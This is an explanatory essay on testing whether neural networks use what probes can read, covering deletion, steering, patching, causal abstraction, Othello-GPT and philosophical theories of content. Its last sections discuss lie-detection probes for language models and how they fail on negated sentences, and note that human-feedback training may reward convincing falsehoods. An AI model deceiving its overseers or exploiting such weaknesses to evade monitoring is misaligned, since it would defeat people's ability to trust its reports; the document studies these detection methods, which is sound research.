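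Changing the label doesn't seem to make some features linear. Researchers have found that two language models, GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, place the days of the week around a circle. If the days were seven evenly spaced points, a straight line could separate any one of them from the rest, so a linear probe for "Is it Monday?" would succeed. A linear regression predicting the day's number, from 1 for Monday to 7 for Sunday, would put Sunday at 5.0 and Friday at 5.8. The model could still represent the order of the days despite this error, and Monday wouldn't need a direction of its own for the Monday probe to succeed. The survey also lists spirals for numbers in addition problems and concentric arrangements for a word's position in a sequence. No straight line can separate two positions that form an inner and an outer ring around the same centre.

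There is also more general evidence that networks hold information that linear probes can't read. Davies and Khakzar discuss experiments in which researchers removed from one layer of BERT all the information about a property that a linear probe could read, then let the model continue. Linear probes could often read the property again at a later layer. The model may have kept it in a nonlinear form and later converted it to a linear one. For a property such as part of speech, the model may also have recomputed it from the neighbouring words. In both cases the earlier layer still contained enough information to recover the property, although a linear probe there would have found nothing.

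A linear probe can fail because the property is absent, but also because the researcher chose the wrong layer, the wrong label or too few examples, or because the network represents the property on a circle rather than along a line. She can make the failure more informative by training a nonlinear probe on the same activations. She can also check whether a linear probe trained on the same number of examples finds a similar property that she knows is there.

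## How to test whether a system uses what a probe can read

To find out whether a network uses a property that a probe can read, a researcher has to change the network's internal state and see what happens to its output. Two invented networks, small enough to work through by hand, show why the probe's score cannot replace this test.

### Two networks with the same hidden state

Both networks have a hidden state of two numbers, (x, z). Each number is +1 or −1, and all four combinations are equally common. Network A outputs x. Network B outputs the product xz, which is +1 when the numbers match and −1 when they differ. (Its next layer can compute this as |x + z| − 1.)

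A linear probe for z only has to copy the second number, so it is always right in both networks. A linear probe for xz fails in both, because it can't tell whether two numbers match. Fitted in the usual way, it will give every state a probability of 0.5. But changing z affects the two networks quite differently:

| Test | Network A (outputs x) | Network B (outputs xz) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe for z | Always right | Always right |
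| Linear probe for xz | No better than a coin toss | No better than a coin toss |
| Set z to 0 | Output stays the same | Output is always 0 |
| Reverse the sign of z | Output stays the same | Output reverses |

The probe for z succeeds in network A even though z has no effect on the output, and the probe for xz fails in network B even though xz is the whole output. A stronger probe wouldn't help, because it would find xz in both networks. No probe of the hidden states can tell the networks apart, because those states are identical and the networks differ only in how they use them.

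### Removing a direction

The most direct test is to delete the property and see whether the network gets worse at its task. If a probe reads the property along a direction w of length 1, the deletion is

h′ = h − (w·h) w

For the activation (3, 1) and the direction (0.6, 0.8), w·h is 2.6, and subtracting 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (1.44, −1.08). The new activation has no component along that direction, so a probe with those weights can't read anything from it.

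After a probe's directions are deleted, a new probe can often recover the property from other directions. Yanai Elazar and colleagues (2021), in *Amnesic Probing*, therefore repeated the deletion on the language model BERT, training a new probe each time on what remained, until linear probes stopped working. BERT could normally name the word at each position in a text about 94 per cent of the time. Removing part-of-speech information cut this to about 62 per cent, while removing the same number of random directions left it at about 90. A probe could also tell, with about 85 per cent accuracy, whether a word began a phrase, but removing that information didn't lower BERT's accuracy at all, so this task didn't depend on it.

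Harding sets a higher standard for showing that a network uses a property. Her ideal deletion makes every plausible probe for the property less certain and leaves probes for all other properties roughly unchanged. If the network's output then gets worse, the network was using the property. The second condition prevents false positives. Suppose a researcher deletes information about which nouns are singular from BERT, which then has to fill the gap in "The man with the children ___ at us". BERT may predict "wave" instead of "waves" because it lacks that information. But the deletion may also have damaged information about how the words are grouped, in which case the error isn't evidence that BERT was using number.

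Harding points out that repeated linear deletion meets neither condition. Nonlinear probes can still read the property afterwards, and the deletion can disturb other properties whose directions overlap with that property's. In network B, linear deletion aimed at xz would remove nothing, since no linear probe finds it, and a researcher might conclude that the network doesn't use its own output. No experiment can check every probe and every other property, so evidence of use comes in degrees. Harding suggests training several probes, controlling for the properties in rival explanations, and comparing the deletion with random changes of the same size.

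A similar mismatch appears in networks that classify images. *Much Easier Said Than Done* reports that removing the units that linear probes rank as most important caused only small drops in performance, and only in some cases. Across four networks, the units that probes picked out overlapped only weakly with those whose removal hurt performance. A unit's selectivity combined with its average activity better predicted the effect of removing it.

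### Adding a direction

Deletion can show that a state matters, but not what it says. Cutting the nerves to the rat's legs would pass a deletion test too. Steering is more informative, because it pushes the state towards a particular value and so allows a prediction about which way the output will change. To make a probe with weights w read a chosen target instead of its current value, a researcher can set

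h′ = h + (target − current) × w / (w·w)

With the same activation and direction as before, lowering the reading from 2.6 to 1.6 means subtracting (0.6, 0.8), which gives (2.4, 0.2).

Beckmann and Queloz (2025) describe the best-known example in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. Researchers at Anthropic found a direction in Claude 3 Sonnet that was active for the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and in pictures. When they held its activation at ten times the normal maximum, the model steered every conversation to the bridge, and when asked about its physical form, it claimed to be the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that the model uses this direction to produce its output.

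The effect closely matches the supposed content, which is some evidence that the model uses the direction to represent it. But the activation was ten times larger than any the model normally produces, so the direction may do something different in ordinary use. A smaller increase that changed answers about bridges but not about lighthouses would be better evidence, even though the effect would be less dramatic.

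### Swapping states between inputs

Patching avoids unnatural values by using a state the network produced on another input. A researcher runs the network on two inputs, saves a state from one run, and inserts it at the same place in the other. If network B receives (+1, +1), it outputs +1. Copying in z from a run on (+1, −1) changes the output to −1, while the same swap in network A leaves the output unchanged. Meng and colleagues used a form of patching, called causal tracing, to look for facts, and exchanging "spider" for "ant" in Claude tested use in much the same way.

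Ideally the two inputs differ only in the property of interest. That is easy to arrange for "he" and "she" but hard for most properties. Harding adds that researchers have to assume the network got the property right for the input they borrow from. That assumption is awkward when they are trying to explain a mistake, so Harding proposes a separate test for that case, which corrects the state.

Patching can also test whether a network uses relations among its states. In *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models a few descriptions, each paired with the word it described, then a new description such as "Earth's natural satellite", for which the answer is "moon". They identified a set of directions that the middle and late layers shared. In separate tests, they deleted the part of the activation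 along these directions, kept only that part, and patched it from one prompt into another, comparing each effect with that of random directions. They also took the difference between two concepts under one set of examples, translated it into the directions found under another set, and added it there to see whether the answer moved from one concept towards the other. They conclude that the models depend on these directions for their answers. The transfer test is the most interesting for structural correspondence, because it can succeed only if the relations between concepts carry over from one prompt to the next and later layers respond to them.

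### Matching a whole algorithm

A researcher who thinks she knows the network's algorithm can test all its steps together, using a method Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021). She writes down the algorithm, pairs each of its variables with part of the network, and checks whether changing the part has the same effect as changing the variable.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and we think it adds the first two and then the third. We run it on 1, 2 and 3, but replace the state that we think holds the sum of the first two numbers with the same state from a run on 4, 1 and 2. If we are right, the copied state holds 5, and the network should answer 5 + 3 = 8. If the state actually holds the sum of the last two numbers, the copied value is 3, and the network should answer 1 + 3 = 4. We repeat this for many pairs of inputs and report how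 often the network gives the answer we predicted.

Swapping the state is a much stricter test than checking whether performance drops when the state is deleted. Both hypotheses about the adding network imply that the state matters, so deleting it can't distinguish between them, but swapping it can.

### The Othello network

Researchers have applied most of these tests to the small network trained on Othello. Each move on the eight-by-eight board must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour.

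Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer language model to continue lists of Othello moves. The training data contained only the names of squares, with no rules or description of the board. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the model's top-ranked move was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. Memorisation alone doesn't explain this result, because the error rate on new games was still only 0.02 per cent when they left out every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves.

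They then trained probes to say whether each square was black, white or empty. The best linear probe was wrong on 20.4 per cent of squares, not much better than the 26.7 per cent for an untrained network. A nonlinear probe with one hidden layer was wrong on only 1.7 per cent. Nanda, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, calls such evidence suggestive but far from conclusive, because a strong enough probe could work out the board by itself. The same nonlinear probe was wrong on at least 25 per cent of squares in the untrained network, which partly answers this objection by showing that the probe needed something the network had gained in training.

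To test whether the network used what the probe could read, Li and colleagues gradually changed the network's activations until the probe's output for one square changed to a different disc. If a row has an empty square, then an opponent's disc, then mine, I can legally play on the empty square because that traps the opponent's disc. Changing the middle disc to mine makes that move illegal unless it traps a disc in another direction. If the network uses the information the probe reads, its moves should match the legal moves on the edited board. When the edited board had eight legal moves, for example, the researchers took the network's eight most probable moves and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves missing.

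| Edit | Errors per board without the edit | Errors per board after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Change a disc, board reachable in a real game (Li and colleagues) | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Change a disc, board unreachable in a real game (Li and colleagues) | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Change a disc by adding one direction (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc by adding one direction (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.73 | 0.02 |

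Each wrong move counts as two errors, one for being on the list and one for displacing a legal move, so an average of 0.12 errors means about one wrong move in every seventeen boards. The results on unreachable boards are the most impressive. Those boards can't have appeared in training, so the network can't have learned the legal moves for each one separately.

The lower half of the table comes from *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023). Linear probes can read the board once the labels are "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white, so the researchers no longer had to adjust activations step by step. Adding the direction for "mine" or "empty" worked just as well.

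The edits have to reach several layers to work. Li and colleagues found that if they changed a disc in one layer, the next layer could change it back, because later layers also draw on earlier information that the edit hasn't touched. Editing five layers in succession worked best. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) instead edited one layer at a time and compared layers. It reports that even a one-layer model holds linear information about the board, but that the models use such information only in certain layers and at certain stages of a game.

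The network's representation of the board doesn't explain everything the network does. Nanda and colleagues expected it to compute the board first and then the legal moves. But from about move 30, halfway through the game, they often found correct moves in an earlier layer than the correct board. Near the end most empty squares are legal moves, so a cruder rule may be enough. Editing the board in these late positions still cut the errors from 1.99 to 0.11. The network seems to have more than one way of finding legal moves and to use the board in at least one of them.

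Later work has extended the result and complicated it. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and recovered the board with up to 99 per cent accuracy, which they call considerably stronger evidence for the hypothesis. Their result shows that the finding holds across models, but accurate recovery doesn't add to the evidence that a model uses the board, which still rests on the edits. A 2024 post, *OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics*, argued that the network computes the board with many separate rules, each of which covers a few squares in particular circumstances. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model permits the same continuations when different move orders lead to the same position. A model trained on random games did well, but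 one trained on championship games did not.

None of this undermines the evidence from the edits, because a network can build its board representation with a patchwork of rules and still use the result. But the later checks do give reason not to assume that its weights contain anything like the rulebook.

### Readable without any visible use

Tijl Grootswagers, Radoslaw Cichy and Thomas Carlson (2018), in *Finding Decodable Information That Can Be Read Out in Behaviour*, applied the distance test that Ritchie and colleagues recommend to human brain activity. They could decode an object's category from activity throughout the visual parts of the brain. But only some of those regions had activity patterns whose distance from the classifier's boundary predicted how people categorised the object, and the prediction was strongest towards the front of the underside of the temporal lobe. Hu, Jiang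 and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite this as evidence that a brain region can hold information that isn't used to produce the behaviour. The experiment measured activity without changing it, so a region could predict behaviour because its activity varies with that of the region that produces the behaviour. The brain may also use the other regions for something besides categorising.

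Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, studied a model called π0.5 that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They wanted to know whether it keeps track of how much of a task remains, and they distinguish three claims:

- *Weak decodability:* a linear probe can read the property on new examples of the kind it was trained on.
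- *Strong decodability:* the same probe also gives the right reading after someone changes the inputs on which the property depends.
- *Steerability:* changing the state along the probe's direction makes the model act as it would if the property had really changed.

A probe on the earliest language layer accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in remaining time. But when the researchers replaced "pear" with "apple" in the instruction, the probe's output hardly changed, although the robot's progress towards the new goal should have dropped to zero. The probe was apparently using only the images. The researchers then trained a new probe on a later layer, with training data that included swapped instructions labelled as no progress. It responded to the swap, but accounted for only 33 per cent of the variation in ordinary cases. Their definition of strong decodability requires a probe to pass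 without retraining, so this result is weaker evidence of it than the term suggests.

The researchers tried to steer the robot by shifting the early probe's reading by a fifth of the task, but probes on later layers registered no change, and the robot's movements didn't come to resemble those from later in the task. This test used one layer and one strength, and the early probe's reading didn't depend on the instruction, so the test doesn't show whether the signal in the later layer is usable. Stronger evidence comes from ten trials with a swapped fruit, in all of which the robot still reached for the original one, even though a probe could read that the instruction no longer matched the scene. The reading can still be useful to an observer, since the early probe detected stalled robots about as well as methods that need examples of failure.

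Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, looked for the same gap at different stages of training. Xun tested six sizes of Pythia, a family of language models with public copies saved throughout training, at eight stages each and on four kinds of task. From the first stage examined, probes could read the right answer almost perfectly in every model. Xun then moved the model's internal state a fixed distance along the probe's direction and compared the effect on its answer with that of moves in random directions. In 43 of the 48 combinations of size and stage, the effect was no greater than chance would produce. In four early ones it pushed the model away from the right answer, and in one it helped.

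If steering had no effect, we would still expect about two of the 48 results to fall outside the chance range, so five exceptions are only weak evidence of real effects. The fixed step may also explain some of the early harm. In the largest model, the step was about 26 times the activation's typical extent along that direction at the first stage, but less than half that extent by the end.

This single-author preprint tests one type of edit, at one place in the network, on simple answer-format tasks. Xun repeated the study on only two sizes of another model family, found smaller effects, and rates that replication as weak. The measurements also get noisier as the models get larger. The largest effect in the study was 0.016, less than the typical effect of a random direction in the two largest models. For those models, the study can't distinguish a small effect from none.

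A network may use a property even if steering along a probe's direction has no effect, because the direction that best reads out the property can differ from the direction in which activations shift when the property changes. Suppose one unit holds s + n, where s is the property (+1 or −1) and n is a little noise, and another unit holds only n. The best probe subtracts the second unit from the first, which leaves exactly s. Suppose the network adds the two units and gets s + 2n, so its output depends almost entirely on s. Pushing along the probe's direction raises the first unit and lowers the second by the same amount, so the sum doesn't change and neither does the output. Pushing along the difference between the average activations for s = +1 and s = −1 would change the output, because it changes only the first unit.

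Stefan Haufe and colleagues explained this difference for brain imaging in 2014. Xun accepts that the experiment tests whether a direction good for reading is also good for writing. The results suggest that it often isn't. The larger models' own answers increasingly separated right from wrong during training, so information about the answer must have reached the output by some route.

### How interventions mislead

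An edit can produce exactly the predicted effect through a pathway that the network never normally uses. Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda showed this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023). We can see how by adding to network A a third unit, d, which is always 0 in ordinary use. The network outputs +1 if x + 2d is positive and −1 if it is negative, so normally it still outputs x and ignores z.

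Suppose a researcher patches along a direction that combines z and d in equal parts. She starts with the state (−1, −1, 0), for which the output is −1, and patches in activity from a run in which z is +1. The two states differ by 2 in z and are the same in d, but the patch adds 1 to both. The new state is (−1, 0, 1). Since −1 + 2 is positive, the output becomes +1, matching z in the other run. The same happens in the other direction, so whenever the two runs differ in z, the patched output matches the z value from the other run. The researcher will conclude that the network uses z, but her patch changed the output by turning a difference in z, which the network does not use, into activity in d, which is normally inactive.

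Makelov and colleagues found such directions in the language model GPT-2, both in a task that requires choosing the right name to end a sentence and in the recall of facts. They think the effect helps to explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts in layers where tracing had found little. They also suggest a check, in which the researcher removes from the direction whatever the rest of the network can't read, then patches again. Here that leaves only d, which is 0 in both runs, so the effect disappears. If the network carried the property along the direction, removing the unread part would not change the effect.

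Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues (2024) replied that some good explanations would count as illusions by this definition, and that the cases in GPT-2 resulted from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The two groups agree about the arithmetic but disagree about how often researchers will be fooled in practice. A direction found by searching for the largest effect on the output is more likely to mislead than one found without looking at the output.

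The effects of the Othello edits are hard to explain by a normally silent pathway. That pathway would have to turn thousands of different changes to the board into the right lists of legal moves, including for boards that can't occur in a game. Training would have had to produce something very like a working model of Othello that the network doesn't normally use.

Backup routes cause the opposite error, in which an edit has little effect even though the network was using the information it removed. Hu and colleagues note that when researchers remove attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between words, later parts can partly compensate, by amounts that vary with the input. Callum McDougall, Neel Nanda and colleagues identified one cause. Some heads copy an earlier word into the prediction, and others suppress words that the model is predicting too confidently.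 When researchers remove the copying heads, the suppressing heads have nothing to suppress, so the output changes less than it otherwise would. In one narrow task, this accounted for 39 per cent of the compensation. Researchers can guard against the error by holding later components at their original values while measuring the effect, or by editing several layers together, as in the Othello experiments.

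Compensation also makes the timing of a test important. Hu and colleagues note that suddenly silencing one brain region in zebra finches disrupts their song at once, but birds with permanent damage to that region soon sing again. They take this to mean that the sudden silencing disturbed other circuits further along, and so exaggerated the region's own contribution.

Causal abstraction has a different weakness when researchers may pair variables with parts of the network in arbitrarily complicated ways. Denis Sutter and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, some such pairing will match any network to any algorithm. As long as a hidden state still distinguishes every input, a complicated enough map can identify the input, run the algorithm itself, and translate the result into whatever hidden state leads to the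 right output. They obtained perfect causal abstraction scores on the name-choosing task from language models with random weights, which couldn't do the task.

This is the same problem as the overpowered probe, and similar safeguards help. The researcher can allow only simple pairings, such as linear ones, and check that the same method fails on an untrained network. Sutter and colleagues object that restricting pairings to linear ones needs its own justification, because networks may not store everything linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Thomas Icard, 2025) connects the problem with prediction and generalisation. If a pairing learned on some inputs also predicts the effects of swaps on very different ones, it has probably captured something about the network, since a pairing that only recognises familiar inputs would not be expected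 to do this. This test seems better than restricting the pairings, because it doesn't require us to know in advance what form the network's states take.

### Stimulating a monkey's visual cortex

Neuroscience offers a good example of such a test. Area V5 of the monkey's brain, also known as MT, contains clusters of cells that respond most strongly to the same direction of motion. In *Cortical Microstimulation Influences Perceptual Judgements of Motion Direction* (1990), Daniel Salzman, Kenneth Britten and William Newsome trained monkeys to watch a cloud of moving dots, only some of which moved together, and report the direction those dots shared. The researchers first recorded from a cluster to find the direction it responded to most. Then, on randomly chosen trials, they passed a weak current through it while the monkey watched the dots. On those trials the monkeys chose the cluster's direction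 more often, although they were rewarded for reporting how the dots really moved.

The experiment has the same design as steering along a probe's direction. The researchers identified what the cells respond to and predicted a specific change in behaviour before they intervened. A general disturbance of the monkey's vision wouldn't explain the result, because the predicted change depended on which cluster was stimulated. Many cells in V5 also prefer a certain depth, and Gregory DeAngelis, Bruce Cumming and Newsome (1998) found that stimulating clusters of these cells biased judgements of depth instead. This makes it less likely that the current simply prompted an eye movement, which is how the monkeys gave their answers. Damage to V5 also makes monkeys worse at judging motion, at least for a time, so the evidence includes deletion as well as steering.

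Stimulating a brain with an electrode is less precise than editing a network. The electrode makes many cells fire together in a way they normally wouldn't, and it may excite fibres that only pass through the area. In the Othello experiments, researchers could change one square at a time and check the whole list of moves that should follow. Xun's experiment was the same kind of test as Salzman's but mostly found no effect. In the monkeys, researchers stimulated cells that normally carry the signal, whereas a probe's direction may combine units in proportions that only the probe uses.

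Negative results can also mislead, because the brain may compensate for an inactivated area. Cells in a parietal area called LIP become steadily more active as a monkey gathers evidence about the dots, and an observer can read the coming decision from them. Leor Katz and colleagues (2016) temporarily inactivated LIP and found no measurable effect on the monkeys' decisions, although inactivating V5 severely impaired them. This seemed to show that the brain doesn't use the information that can be decoded from LIP. But when Danique Jeurissen and colleagues (2022) inactivated LIP on one side of the brain in four monkeys, the monkeys' choices were clearly biased at first. The bias faded within a session and over successive sessions while the cells were still inactive, apparently because other areas took over. A researcher who averaged over enough trials could have missed LIP's contribution.

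## How to tell what a state represents, and when it is wrong

An experiment can show that a system uses a state without showing what the state represents. Suppose a network sorts photographs of mushrooms into poisonous and edible, and one of its hidden units switches on for red caps. If colour correctly predicts poison in 95 per cent of a researcher's photographs, she will find that the unit detects poison with 95 per cent accuracy, although it responds only to colour. Switching the unit on makes the network answer "poisonous", but we would expect the same result whether the unit represents poison or a red cap that the network treats as a sign of poison.

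To tell whether the unit detects red caps or poison, she needs photographs in which the two don't go together. Of her 1,000 photographs, 50 show either a harmless red mushroom or a poisonous one of another colour. The unit's response matches the cap colour in all 50, so as a poison detector it would be wrong about every one. If she had no such photographs, she would have to make some, for example by recolouring some of the caps.

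She now knows what the unit responds to, but not whether the unit is wrong when it responds to a harmless red mushroom. If the response means "red cap", it is correct, and the error occurs in a later step. If it means "poisonous", the response itself is wrong. More measurements of the unit's responses won't settle which of these it means. Philosophers have mostly discussed this problem using the example of an animal that makes the same kind of mistake.

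### Flies and pellets

Certain cells in a frog's visual system respond to small dark things moving past and make the frog snap its tongue at them. In a pond, these things are nearly always flies or other insects, but if an experimenter flicks a lead pellet past the frog, the cells fire and the frog swallows the pellet.

The frog seems to have mistaken the pellet for a fly. But if its cells represent whatever makes them fire, they represent "fly or pellet", and the frog made no mistake. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, because anything that could wrongly trigger the state becomes another alternative in its content. Treating the most frequent cause as the content doesn't solve the problem. A frog in a laboratory might see more pellets than flies, and we would say that it makes many mistakes, not that its cells now represent "pellet".

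Most solutions appeal to function. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump, because that is how hearts helped earlier animals survive. If the frog's signal also has a function, it can fail to perform that function. Philosophers disagree about which part of the frog's history determines what the signal's function is.

Ruth Millikan decides what the frog's signal represents by looking at its consumer, the part of the frog that acts on it. When snapping helped earlier frogs survive, it did so because what they caught was food, not because it was dark and moving. On her account, the signal therefore represents food, and it is wrong when a pellet triggers it.

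Karen Neander starts with the producer, the visual system that sends the signal. Evolution favoured visual systems that responded to small, dark, moving things by detecting size, contrast and movement, not nutrients. So the signal represents something small, dark and moving. A pellet fits that description, so responding to one is not an error. The signal is wrong only if the visual system malfunctions, as when a damaged cell fires at a large, pale snail.

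Shea asks what explains success at the frog's task. As Williams (2025) explains in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, the frog's snapping became a stable habit because the little black things it snapped at tended to be flies, or nutritious, not because they were little and black. Catching a pellet is therefore a failure at the task.

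| | What settles the content | What the signal represents | Is it wrong about a pellet? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Millikan | What the consumer needed for its past successes | Frog food | Yes |
| Neander | What the producer has the function of responding to | Something small, dark and moving | No |
| Shea | What explains success at the task | A fly, or something nutritious that flies | Yes |

Millikan's method can give strange results when what triggers a response differs greatly from what the animal needs. Paul Pietroski imagined creatures called kimu that like the colour red and climb a hill each morning towards the sunrise. Their taste for red survived only because on the hill they escape predators called snorfs. Millikan's account seems to imply that their response to red means "no snorfs this way", although no kimu could recognise a snorf. Neander's account avoids this result and fits how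 neuroscientists explain vision, by finding the size, contrast and movement that cells respond to. But on her account a frog with a stomach full of lead may never have misrepresented anything, so she has to explain its bad meals by the difference between what it detected and what it needed.

Perhaps the theories answer different questions, one about what a frog's eyes detect and the other about why snapping benefited its ancestors. The choice between them still affects where we look for a fault. In the mushroom network, an engineer who agrees with Neander would look at the step from "red cap" to "poisonous", while one who agrees with Millikan would say the unit itself had failed.

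### A creature without a history

All three theories make content depend on the past. Donald Davidson posed the best-known challenge to this idea in *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987). He imagines that lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp and destroys him as he stands nearby. By coincidence, it also turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. This "Swampman" walks to Davidson's house and seems to recognise his friends. But no evolution or learning produced its brain, so its states have no functions of the required kind. If content depends on such functions, Swampman has no thoughts when it leaves the swamp, which is hard to believe of something whose brain works exactly as Davidson's did.

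Millikan and Neander accept this result. They reply that they are explaining what content is in actual animals, and that an imaginary duplicate doesn't refute them, just as a liquid that merely looks like water wouldn't refute chemistry. Swampman's heart would also pump blood without having the function of pumping it. In Shea's version, functions can come from learning and from what helps a single organism to persist, as well as from natural selection. Swampman could therefore acquire some functions soon after it started finding food, although its states would still have no content at first.

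Similarly, a random number generator might, by an absurd coincidence, produce the weights of the trained Othello network. Every edit to its internal board would change its moves just as it would in the trained network. If functions need a history, only the trained network represents a board, although no intervention could tell the two apart. One response, which Harding adopts, is to let the researcher choose the task and then ask how well a state serves it. This gives both networks the same content, but the researcher then sets the standard for what counts as an error.

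### Which training fixes the function?

Real networks have a history because they are trained. According to Beckmann and Queloz, Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that training is a form of selection and so gives a network's states functions. If a state has the function of representing the Golden Gate Bridge, its activation for some other bridge is an error. But a modern language model goes through several kinds of training, which can set different standards for what counts as a mistake.

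Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it. A language model that nobody has retrained still completes "the capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw", which is now false but still correctly predicts what people will write. Pre-training adjusts a model's weights according to how well it predicts the next token in existing text, so a false continuation counts as correct if the text contains it. If a model has had no other training, its task is therefore to predict text, and it does this successfully when it answers "Warsaw".

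Developers then often tune the model with human feedback. People compare its answers and may look for honesty and helpfulness. A second network learns to predict their preferences, and its scores guide further training. Williams concludes that a tuned model can have the task of giving true answers, in which case "Warsaw" would be a failure.

People can reward only what they believe is true, which weakens this conclusion. A convincing falsehood gets the same score as a truth, so we could say that training selected for answers that people accept. That brings back the disjunction problem, with convincing falsehoods in place of pellets. Williams can reply that truth often causes the approval. But approval is what changes the weights, much as food is what keeps a frog alive, and on that comparison approval is a better candidate than truth for what determines the function.

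It is harder still to tell what a state represents when a model learns from its prompt. Given a few examples in which "blue" labels happy sentences and "green" labels sad ones, a model may use the labels correctly without any change to its weights. Harding finds it unclear whether this kind of learning can give a state a function. Millikan's work suggests one way it could. A chameleon's skin has the function of matching the background, so a particular pattern of brown can have the function of matching a particular branch, even if no earlier chameleon had that pattern. If training favoured models that pick up patterns from prompts, a state could likewise get a temporary function from the prompt.

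Harding adds that selection acts on whole models, since people stop using unsuccessful ones. None of this yields an agreed ranking of the different histories, so a researcher who calls an output a mistake should specify the task she is judging it by.

### Correcting the state

Even when we agree that an answer is wrong, we may not know which state caused the error. For example, BERT may have rejected "John danced waltzes across the room" because it represented "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, Harding proposes changing the state so that it represents "waltzes" as a noun and seeing whether the answer improves.

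She uses probes to check the change. Let h be the activation, a(h) the activation after the edit, and p the correct label. For every successful probe g that reads parts of speech in a way the rest of the network plausibly could, the edit must satisfy

D(p ‖ g(a(h))) < D(p ‖ g(h))

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. When one label is certainly correct, D is −log₂ of the probability that the probe gives that label. If a probe gives "noun" a probability of 0.2, the divergence is 2.32 bits, and an edit that raises the probability to 0.9 reduces it to 0.15 bits. As in her deletion test, the outputs of probes for other properties should barely change. The state misrepresented "waltzes" if BERT gives the sentence a higher chance of being grammatical after the edit.

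Harding distinguishes this from a case in which the activations carry no information about parts of speech. BERT's error would then come from not representing the property, so there would be no representation to correct. The edit might also just push BERT towards the answer "grammatical". To check this, one could make the same change in "John waltzes across the room", where "waltzes" is a verb. If the edit works by changing the part of speech, it should make BERT less likely to accept this sentence.

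We can use the correction test to find an error only after we have decided what the state is about and what counts as doing better. Suppose we silence the frog's cells as a pellet goes past, and the frog doesn't snap. If the property we chose is "food", we have corrected a false signal, and the frog is better off. If we chose "small, dark, moving thing", the signal was already true and there was no error to correct.

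### Probes for truth

Researchers have run into these problems most often when looking for a state that represents whether a statement is true. If a language model had such a state, a probe might reveal when the model was writing something it internally represented as false.

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell collected 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, including animals, cities and inventions. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to tell true statements from false ones using a model's activations for five topics, then tested them on the sixth. Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the experiment on a larger model with an extra topic in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), and the probes were between 69 and 97 per cent accurate.

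Collin Burns and colleagues had already tried to do without labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). They used pairs of opposite statements, such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat". Their method trains a probe to give each statement a probability, p⁺ for the first and p⁻ for the second, and minimises the average of

(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

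The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for opposites. The second stops the probe from giving everything a probability of 0.5. The probes were often more than 80 per cent accurate, and slightly more accurate on average than the models' own answers. But they were only 62.1 per cent accurate on GPT-J, the only model in the study that works purely by continuing text, as most current language models do.

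Levinstein and Herrmann then tested both methods on sentences containing "not". Probes like Azaria and Mitchell's were 81 to 83 per cent accurate on plain scientific facts but only 37 to 41 per cent accurate on negated ones, which is worse than guessing. Adding the plain versions of the same facts and negated sentences about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to only 53 to 60 per cent.

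The method of Burns and colleagues scored at most 57 per cent on these simple pairs. In one layer, the probe's output averaged 0.99 for plain sentences and 0.01 for negated ones. It had learned to detect "not", which satisfies both parts of the formula almost perfectly whether or not the sentences are true.

Levinstein and Herrmann also explain why even an accurate probe might not reveal what a model believes. Suppose a woman's uncle is always wrong about share prices. She can make excellent forecasts by reversing his, but they aren't his beliefs, and he still buys shares based on what he believes. Likewise, a probe that extracts the truth from a model's activations may use them in a way the model never does.

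### Truth and association

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) looked for a more general truth direction in three sizes of the LLaMA-2 model. They suggested that a model might represent both whether a statement is true and whether the things it mentions are associated. For example, "Paris" and "France" are associated even in the false sentence "Paris is not in France".

An invented example shows how this can make a probe misclassify sentences. Suppose one number in the activation is +1 for true and −1 for false, and another is +2 when the places go together and −2 when they don't. In plain sentences, the two numbers always have the same sign. A probe fitted only to those sentences gives the larger number more weight, using the weights (1, 2).

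| Sentence | Truth | Association | Probe fitted to plain sentences | Probe fitted to all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +2 | 5 | 1 |
| Paris is in Poland | −1 | −2 | −5 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | +2 | 3 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Poland | +1 | −2 | −3 | 1 |

The probe fitted to plain sentences misclassifies every negated sentence, although the activation contains the truth in a form that a linear probe can read. Fitting a probe to all four sentences removes the problem.

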